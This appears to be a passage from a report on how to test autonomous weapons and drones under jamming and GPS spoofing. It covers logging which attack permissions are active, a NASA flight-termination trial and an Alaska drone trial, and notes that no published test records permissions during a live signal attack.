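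Recording whether each of six permissions is on or off, ten times a second, takes only about 27 kilobytes an hour. Explaining why a permission changed takes far more data, such as sensor readings and the software's internal calculations. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends collecting such data, a method it calls "cognitive instrumentation", but warns about the data volume and cost and says that resources for the method are lacking.

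Testers also need to compare the permission record with an independent measurement of the munition's actual position and a record of the signals they transmitted, all timed by the same clock. If a false signal has shifted the munition's calculated position, its own log may show that an attack was permitted. Testers should note whether the operator could still see the video and stop an attack, because losing that ability may leave the permission state unchanged. The log must be stored on board or sent over a link that the jammer doesn't affect. Barajas and colleagues stored their robot's data locally for this reason.

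Oktenli's article is an opinion piece and reports no tests of the method. The idea doesn't depend on his particular recovery rule, so testers could use the same record to compare how much a fast rule and a slow rule each improve safety, and how often each stops the weapon from doing its job.

### What the published tests show

The closest published flight test was of a missile safety system and did not include an adversary. In September 2025, Agte, Santos and Marzolf flew an automatic flight termination system on a crewed NASA aircraft, as they describe in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (2026). Such a system ends a missile's flight if the missile leaves its permitted area, but on the aircraft it only sent the signal to do so.

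The system issued the termination command when the aircraft crossed a boundary and when the testers simulated a loss of GPS. As planned, it also switched off its ability to end the flight after the aircraft crossed a preset "gate". Agte and colleagues report that it passed every configured test, which is good evidence that the triggers worked with inputs that had not been falsified.

They did not test false positions. Since the system relies on GPS, a false position might make it end a healthy flight, or calculate that it had crossed the gate and switch itself off too soon. It is unknown whether the system would accept such a position. This is less of a concern on a controlled test range than in combat.

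The Alaska trial involved real jamming, but its published results are mostly descriptive. Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) reports that one attack drone repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed, and that it crashed into a hill, although its navigation didn't depend on satellites. Another flew past its target, crashed and caught fire. Both improved by the end of the four-day trial. The project's leader said it was too early to separate the effects of jamming from software faults, and the reports don't cover whether either drone changed mode.

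No published test appears to show what a weapon was permitted to do at each moment during a live attack on its signals. A permission record would provide this information. Militaries may have such records and keep them secret.
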